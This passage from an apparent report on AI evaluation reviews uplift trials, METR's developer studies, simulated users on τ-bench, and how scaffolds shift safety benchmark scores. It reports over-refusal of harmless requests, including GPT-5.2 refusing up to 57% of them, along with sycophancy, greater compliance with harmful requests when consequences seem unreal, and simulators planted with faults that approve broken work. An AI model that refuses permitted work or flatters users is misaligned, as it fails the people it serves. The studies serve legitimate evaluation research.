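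The laboratory trial also had a stricter measure of success, because participants had to complete every core task, while Zhang's participants could gain credit on one question after failing another. As a hypothetical example, suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. If a model raises the chance for each task to 48%, the chance of completing all three rises to only about 11%, a difference too small to detect reliably in a trial of 153 people.

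Time may also have mattered. Over eight weeks, people without a model can find out much of what they could have learned from one on the first day, so part of the model's benefit is getting that information earlier. On one laboratory task, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner.

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two studies' results, since both used much the same ones. Safeguards don't explain it either. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content), which should have made them more helpful. In the computer study, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

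In both studies, people seem to have got less out of the models than they could have. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier use didn't predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, so telling people to use the models more might not have been enough.

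The computer study doesn't measure practical danger because it leaves out the manual work. The laboratory trial includes that work, but its interval is too wide for the result to be reassuring. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and users' skills all improve.

### When developers no longer want to work without AI

Trials with experts have different problems. METR (2026) reports on two trials with experienced software developers. In the first, from early 2025, 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

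In August 2025 METR began a second trial of newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI tools, which slowed developers down in the first trial, probably now speed them up, but that the estimates of how much are unreliable because of who took part and what they worked on.

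Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The trial also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 earlier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Suppose AI halves the time on half of a developer's tasks and saves nothing on the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If she withholds 40% of the tasks where AI helps, the remaining ones make up 37.5% of what she submits, and the measured saving falls to about 19%. Random assignment can't correct this bias, because it happens after she has chosen what to submit.

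An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this account. It found a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Measuring time had also become harder. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some produced more documentation or different code when they had AI. Asking developers how much faster they are with AI is not a good substitute for timing them, because METR found in the first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable. METR's options for future studies include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks not chosen by the developers.

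### An answer can be safe for one user and unsafe for another

Whether an answer is safe also depends on who receives it. Advice to skip breakfast is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Evaluators who score the answer without knowing who will receive it have to assume some kind of average user.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of a model's answer depends on the user. They put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, where high vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic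 user and once for the person in the profile.

The answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, but the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. An overall average would hide that low score, as it did with the shop's disputes.

Users may only partly solve this problem by describing their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they were most likely to share. The two lists were nearly the same, with an average of 4.5 facts out of 5 in common for health questions. But people may not share what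 they say they would. In more than half of the medical transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, users gave incomplete information at the start.

The exact scores are less reliable than their direction. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of professionals, and o3 may give an answer a lower score because the user is described as poor, ill and isolated, whatever the answer says. Adding a profile did not by itself lower the scores, since those for low-vulnerability users stayed level or rose. A developer could use the method as it stands to find answers that a doctor or financial adviser should review, but not to certify that a chatbot is safe for vulnerable people.

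### How to design an uplift trial

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified nine threats to validity from interviews with 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift trials. Most of these threats result from a few design decisions.

The designers first have to define the quantity they want to estimate. In its simplest form it is

uplift = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

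where Y(1) is the result a person would get with access to the model and Y(0) the result the same person would get without it. Nobody can observe both for one person at one time, so researchers assign access at random and compare the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a template for the resulting claim, which names the population, the task, the kind of access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial it would read roughly as follows: among people with minimal laboratory experience, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed the completion rate by −1.4 percentage points, compared with the internet alone. Written this way, the claim can hardly pass for one about experts or later models.

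The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the model, including people who barely used it, with everyone assigned to the control group. Comparing heavy users with light users would lose the benefit of random assignment, because heavy users may be keener or more skilled to begin with.

**The control group.** Uplift is measured by comparing people who use a model with a control group, so it depends on what the control group can use. If search engines already include AI answers, a control group with "ordinary internet access" has some AI too. If the researchers block those answers, the comparison reflects conditions that are becoming less common. The right control group depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A government asking how much AI has changed a risk needs a control group without AI, while a company deciding whether to release a new model may need one with the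 models people already have. Small details of a study can also remove an effect. On one task in the computer study, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the group with models scored 53% against 58% for the control group. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided the help people would otherwise have got from a model.

Researchers also have to keep AI from influencing the control group, whose members may use it secretly or pick up tips from people who have it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites on the laboratory's devices and network and kept the two groups in separate rooms, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use of AI. The practitioners also suggest letting participants admit to violations afterwards without penalty, so that researchers can exclude the affected data.

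**Participants and training.** Trials often recruit whoever is available, such as law students instead of lawyers, whose time is too expensive. Participants' skill with AI also varies and changes quickly. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance it across the groups. They can also train everyone, as Hong and colleagues did for four hours, but the result then applies to people with that much training. Participants know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers can't prevent this, but they can keep graders from knowing who had the model.

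**Model version.** Unlike a drug, a model may change during a trial. One practitioner noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model and could no longer get the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and some the new, the trial mixes two treatments. If everyone gets the new version at once, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service rather than of one model. The laboratory trial deliberately allowed this, giving participants GPT-5 when it came out in the seventh week. To study one particular model, researchers need the developer to keep a fixed version available throughout.

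**Outcome and sample size.** The outcome a trial measures has to represent the harm of concern. A trial can follow only a few of the routes to that harm, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on another. Recording intermediate steps helps when few participants finish the whole task, as it did in the laboratory trial.

The number of participants depends heavily on how often people succeed without help. For success rates p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

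n = 8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real improvement with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and detecting a doubling of that rate would have taken about 350 people per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would require even more people. Few teams can afford an eight-week laboratory course for that many people, so a pilot is worth running first to get a realistic success rate.

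The two remaining threats arise after the trial. Companies often publish too little for outsiders to know whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took an exam or planned a project. Readers also tend to treat a result about how people use a model today as a forecast of how they will use it after years of practice. Unlike a benchmark, a trial can't simply be rerun on the next model, because it needs new participants each time. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

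### Whether novices are the right people to study

Critics of the biology trials often say that results from undergraduates are weak evidence about the people most likely to cause a catastrophe. A trained scientist can ask sharper questions, recognise a wrong answer and put a right one into practice, so expertise should raise a, u and v in the earlier formula. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference in expertise is one reason their results look so much weaker than reports of AI helping trained researchers.

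The criticism is right if the claim is about what the most capable misusers could do. But experts don't necessarily gain more than novices, because v is also high for someone who could succeed without the model. Experts also don't always use models well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Measuring experts' uplift requires a trial that compares experts with and without the model, and neither biology study made that comparison.

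Novices are the right people to study when asking whether a model increases the number of people who can do something dangerous. Novices far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their success rate could matter. But the average novice may not be the relevant one. If one person in 1,000 has the persistence and talent to get unusual help from a model, a group of 77 has a 93% chance of including no one like that.

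Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so every misuse trial relies on substitutes. A stronger design would recruit people at several levels of skill, train some of them thoroughly in using the models, and report the best performances along with the average. It would also test the models alone on the same tasks wherever possible. When a model alone does much better than the people using it, as on several of the computer-based biology tests, the measured uplift could rise as people learn to use the model, even if the model doesn't change.

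## How well simulated users stand in for people

Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat, so many testers have a language model play the user. A simulated user costs cents per conversation and can repeat one scenario hundreds of times with different agents. In the medical trial, however, simulated patients did better with the chatbots than real participants did, which is a reason for caution. Two studies in 2026 measured this gap for customer service agents by running a well-known benchmark with people in place of the simulated customers.

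### How the test loop works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks for an online shop's agent and 50 for an airline's. In one shop task, the model playing the customer gets a hidden instruction to act as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and keeps her messages brief.

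The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's policy and tools for looking up and changing orders, and it must find out what she wants by talking to her. When the customer model ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's replies included the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The check is fast and needs no human judge, but it can miss errors. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still pass.

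Simulated users make tests easy to repeat, so testers can also measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also lets them act. In its telecom tasks, the customer holds a mock phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. The researchers also ran the tasks with no customer and gave the agent control of everything. Sharing control with a customer cut success by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Newer models may lose less, but a test without a user can't measure this loss.

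Reviewers found that the simulated customers made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. The errors made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of each group's conversations, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 88% on the shop tasks. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rates to the mock phone, because it limits what the customer can do and gives the customer real readings to report.

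### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 US adults to act out the hidden instructions for all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, always with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, and compared their behaviour with people's on four dimensions:

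- **Communication style (D1):** how long, varied and polite the messages are.
- **Information pattern (D2):** how much the customer reveals, and how early.
- **Clarification (D3):** how often the customer expresses doubt, asks questions or challenges the agent.
- **Error reaction (D4):** how often the customer shows frustration, makes accusations or tries another approach.

Each dimension's score is the average of the scores for several simple counts. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48 out of 100.

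Another term measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bins by difficulty and compute an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total, and the two p's are the agent's success rates. Suppose the agent's success rate with simulated customers is 10 points too high on the easier half of the tasks and 10 points too low on the harder half. Its overall success rate is then exactly right, but the ECE is 0.10.

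The last term, Eval, is 100 minus the average gap, in percent of the scale, between the simulator's ratings of the conversations and people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek was weakest on communication style, scoring 45.1 against 87.4 for people. A tester who only wants a success rate might reasonably prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored only 61.9 overall, but its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people and better than DeepSeek's 0.119.

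Most of the differences between GPT-4o's behaviour as a simulated user and people's behaviour made the agent's job easier. GPT-4o sent a message of three words or fewer in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent said that a reservation didn't match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway, while a person in a similarly confused exchange just repeated "Wrong reservation". The greatest risk to the fictional shop is a customer who lies after a refusal, for example by inventing a sick child, and a simulator this agreeable would probably never do that.

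Telling the simulator to act more like a person did not fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of turns expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

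Researchers have also trained simulators on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work in which assistants did substantially worse with such simulators, and attributes the drop to greater realism. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Their agent also did worse with four specialised simulators, but these followed their role instructions poorly, and one sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more realistic. Training may help more when simulators are used to rate conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings of tutoring and writing conversations tracked people's ratings more closely than prompted simulators' ratings did.

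A simulator can also score well despite serious faults. A separate team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*) planted ten faults in simulators, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Measures adapted from the User-Sim Index study detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. None of the four sets detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. The sessions also involved building things such as apps and games, which is different work from customer service.

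### Whether simulators overstate success

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, shop and airline | 18, shop only, three at each of six difficulty levels |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
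| Success with simulated users | Above 63.6% for most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% | 50% |

Simulators overstated success on average in both studies, but Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction of the error depended on task difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded in only 39.0% of those conversations. Simulation also overstated success on the easiest tasks for participants aged 18 to 34 in all four countries. A benchmark made up mostly of very hard tasks could therefore understate an agent's success with people, even if simulators usually overstate it.

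Part of this pattern arises because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each. A simulated rate of 0% can only err by being too low, and the reverse is true at 100%. Five runs is also a small sample. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five (0.8⁵), which would make it look harder than it is. Neither problem readily explains the drop from 60% to 39%, so that drop is better evidence of overstatement, though it comes from just three tasks. The calibration error that Zhou and colleagues report can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether the simulated rates were too high or too low.

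The gap may also be larger than either study suggests. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which participants had role-played badly. Some real customers are careless too, and excluding people like them probably raised the success rate with people, which narrowed the gap. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. Participants in both studies were also acting out someone else's problem, with none of their own money at stake.

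The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shop tasks with four models simulating the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The exact size of this 9-point gap is uncertain because each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation above 3 points, and the tasks may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data. Still, a developer could report a similar improvement just by changing the simulated customer.

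### Worse fit for some groups

Testing with one default simulated customer gives a single success rate for all users, but success rates with real people differ between groups. Among US participants in a study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited by race and dialect together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

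For participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. With about 40 people per group, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points from sampling noise, so the smaller differences between countries mean little.

Giving the simulator a nationality had mixed effects. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points. A developer would have to compare the simulator with people from each group to know which prompts had helped.

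### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Testers can have people repeat a small part of a simulated test and use the difference to correct the rest. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = simulated rate + average of (result with a person − result with a simulated user)

where the average covers only scenarios tested both ways. Suppose the invented shop's agent succeeds in 76% of 1,000 simulated conversations. On 100 further scenarios, it succeeds with 78% of simulated customers and 66% of people. The correction is −12 points, and the corrected rate is 64%.

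This correction removes the simulator's average bias, but the resulting estimate may not be more precise than one from the 100 people alone, which has a standard error of 4.7 points. That depends on how often the simulated customer and the person produce the same result on the same scenario. If they differ on only 12 scenarios, and in all 12 the agent succeeded with the simulated customer and failed with the person, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, as good as testing with 180 people. If they differ on 40 scenarios, 26 in one direction and 14 in the other, it rises to 6.4 points, and the shop would do better to ignore the simulation.

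Simulated users can reproduce people's overall results while agreeing poorly with them on individual cases. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and a simulated twin of each person then repeated the task. The twins closely matched people's decisions on whether to buy, but only about 2% of pairs chose the same product. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played each of 530 people from 52 countries who had compared four chatbots. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots, but it predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

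The correction can fail badly when the people in the small sample differ from the people who will use the system. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this problem for ratings of chatbot answers. Paid raters may be younger than a product's users, for example, and may skip upsetting material. The researchers built such biases into three datasets. With a standard version of prediction-powered inference, 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating at most 3% of the time.

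One proposed method fits two models. The first predicts a person's rating from the rater, the content and the simulated rating, and the second reweights the human sample to resemble the real users. The method then adds the average prediction for the real users to the reweighted average of the prediction errors in the human sample. It is "doubly robust" because a good enough version of either model can make up for a weaker version of the other. Its intervals contained the true value 86% to 100% of the time, and the 86% came from the only dataset with ratings by real people.

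Even this method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations, much like the assumption behind the transport formula. It also corrects ratings of finished answers, whereas in a conversation what the customer writes changes what the agent does next. The shop therefore needs people to hold the conversations themselves, not just grade simulated ones.

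A correction can also go out of date when the agent changes. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator built from the logs of an agent whose unhelpful answers frustrated customers. If testers tell the simulator to play a frustrated customer, it may stay frustrated with a new agent that answers perfectly. Testers could not detect this from a human sample collected with the old agent.

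### Which claims need people

Simulated users are well suited to finding faults. If an agent gives a simulated customer a wrong refund, that proves the agent can make this mistake, provided the tester checks that the simulated customer followed its instructions. Testers can also use simulated users to rerun the same conversations after every update and catch obvious deterioration.

Comparisons between agents are harder to judge. The ranking result from Kirk and colleagues is encouraging, but neither τ-bench study tested whether simulators rank agents as people do, because each paired people with only one agent. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) adds that comparing two versions of an agent on simulated users amounts to an observational study, since the simulated people may differ between the two versions. A large difference that holds across several simulators is still reasonable evidence.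 When the difference is small, Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise comparing the agents broadly in simulation, having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

Claims about success rates in real use, particular groups of users, or satisfaction need to be tested with people. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half of the rating scale. The automatic database check can't replace asking people either. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, although they may not always have known when the agent broke a rule.

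Simulation is weakest as evidence that a failure never happens. If 3,000 simulated customers try to get a forbidden refund from a shop and all fail, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1%, but only for customers as polite and forthcoming as the simulated ones. Confirming that rate with people would take about 3,000 human conversations, so the shop would do better to cap refunds in its payment software.

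## What tools, scaffolds and further training change

A refund cap is one small part of the software developers put around a model. A product may also split each request into parts, call the model several times, let it search the web or run code, and have a second copy of the model check the result. Developers may train the model further after the tests, as in the study where training for warmth made models more error-prone. These changes can alter the failure rate within each context, and reweighting old results cannot correct for that. They can also bring out abilities that a test missed.

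### Four ways to put a question to a model

Most published safety scores come from asking a model a question and scoring its reply. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether those scores hold when the same model answers through a scaffold. The study compared four arrangements:

- **Direct prompting.** The model receives the question in a single call and answers it.
- **ReAct.** The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. Gringras allowed up to five rounds and supplied a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad.
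- **Multi-agent.** The model drafts an answer, and a second copy with different instructions criticises it for problems such as bias and factual errors. The first copy may then revise the answer once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Each worker sees only its own sub-question, while the final call also sees the original.

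These scaffolds run copies of one model on the same question, whereas a deployed system may also have to deal with independent agents.

Gringras ran six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A third benchmark tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, and checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

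Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the planned main analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. Gringras lists the changes made after that. For example, Gringras added the sycophancy questions late, after noticing that the original set only asked models about their own design. Of 62,808 answers, Gringras discarded 2,696, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the other 60,112.

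### One scaffold lowered the safety score

With direct prompting, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop for map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to affect a deployment decision.

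These averages hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. The table shows the change from direct prompting in percentage points.

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (stereotypes) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

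The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because its gains and losses nearly cancel out. Its loss on BBQ comes mostly from excessive caution. Some BBQ passages state the answer to the question, and others leave it open, so the correct response to those is that nobody can tell. With a critic looking for bias, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on the passages that state the answer and rose slightly on the others.

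The gain for map-reduce on the refusal benchmark is also mixed. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of dangerous ones, down from 94.4%. The average score rose because three quarters of the benchmark's requests are harmless, so it would mislead a company worried about dangerous requests.

### How the answer options went missing

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, the answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but the first worker never received them, the second received them in 3 runs, and the third in 5.

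Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and his grandson, and the question is which of them struggled with a phone app. The options are the grandfather, the grandson and "not enough information". A worker that receives only "Who is more likely to find an app difficult?" has no sign that it can answer "not enough information", and may well fall back on the stereotype. The final call includes all three options, but it also includes the worker's answer.

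To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five of the models.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
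| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for Llama 4, so the missing options explain much of the drop, but not all of it. The exact share is uncertain because the added note also changed the workers' instructions.

Two smaller checks support this explanation. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning was not the problem. DeepSeek also answered 50 BBQ questions through a map-reduce chain in LangChain, a widely used framework, in which the workers saw the original question. It lost only 4 points, compared with 28 in Gringras's own version.

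The 7.3 points therefore measure one implementation of map-reduce on questions that depend on information it drops, not map-reduce in general. But the same fault could easily occur in a real product. If the invented shop split its refund requests in this way, the purchase date might never reach the call that decides on the refund. Gringras recommends checking which instructions reach each call, which takes far less work than another round of safety tests.

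### Opposite effects on different models

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce barely changed the average score, but it changed two models' scores substantially in opposite directions. The share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible reason is that some sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Models went along with the user in 74.6% of these cases and 60.3% of the others. Opus 4.6 repeated such details in half of its questions and Llama 4 in a quarter. Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and it doesn't show that the details caused the agreement. Llama 4 also started so low that it had little room to get worse.

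The instructions inside a scaffold also affect test scores. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only what the reviewing calls were told to look for. A strong instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22.0 points for Mistral. TruthfulQA accuracy rose in all six, by up to 18.7 points, when the reviewing calls were strongly instructed to look for misconceptions. Two products with the same type of scaffold can therefore have different failure rates.

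### Question format and scoring

To follow up on the missing options, Gringras tested the effect of question format without any splitting. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple-choice and in open form. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% in multiple-choice form to 53.3% in open form. Scores also rose on BBQ, from 94.3% to 99.2%, and on TruthfulQA, from 79.3% to 85.0%, but fell from 85.4% to 76.2% on MMLU, which tests knowledge. The least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions but Opus 4.6 on open ones.

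Some of this gap may come from the scoring. A program read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones. Scoring rules had large effects elsewhere in the study. If Gringras had detected refusals by searching for keywords, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. In a side experiment, a script mistook the pronoun "I" for a chosen option, which inflated the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, after statistical checks had missed it.

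### Whether one score can sum up a model's safety

Gringras also found that the benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, and the scaffold for 0.5%. A further 1.5% comes from scaffolds having different effects on different benchmarks, and most of the rest is variation between individual answers.

The large share for benchmarks is not very surprising, since they measure different things. With direct prompting, scores ranged from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ. The small share for scaffolds averages over gains and losses, so it doesn't show that scaffolds are safe. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points across the four arrangements.

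A developer might still want to average everything into one safety score per model. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how far such averages reflect lasting differences between models:

G = V(models) / [V(models) + V(choice)]

V(models) is the variance of the lasting differences between models. V(choice) is the variance from chance and from using these particular benchmarks and scaffolds rather than others. G ranges from 0, where the models' relative positions depend entirely on the choice of tests, to 1, where they would stay the same on any similar set of tests.

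Gringras estimates that G = 0.251. The estimated variance between models is 0.00069, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, and the choice of tests adds a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. One model could therefore easily look better than another just because of the tests used. Using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to only about 0.51.

However, the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the average could be worthless or very reliable. Gemini had no valid sycophancy results, so the calculation includes only five models, too few to estimate differences between models well. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58. This uncertainty is reason enough not to base a release decision on the average. Gringras recommends reporting each model's score for each benchmark and scaffold instead.

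The study did not test for deception or for dangerous abilities such as weapons knowledge or hacking. Its scaffolds had no access to the web or live systems, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded ReAct runs. The small effect of ReAct is therefore weak evidence about agents that rely heavily on tools. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The main finding doesn't depend on Opus, since the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points when Opus is excluded.

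### Strange tests and strange deployments

*AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations*, an online essay, argues that many real deployments are as odd as the alarming safety tests that critics often dismiss as unrealistic. Some programmers run a loop that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt, overnight and unsupervised, until the task is done. Some products include warnings in capital letters in their instructions. Users have reported Gemini models getting stuck in endless reasoning, and a model in that state may keep calling tools.

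Models can also be wrong about their situation. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, it accused him of faking the evidence. The essay cites a finding by Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) that models comply more readily with harmful requests when doing so seems to have no real consequences. A deployed model that can't check the date might therefore mistake a real request for a fictional one and be less careful with it.

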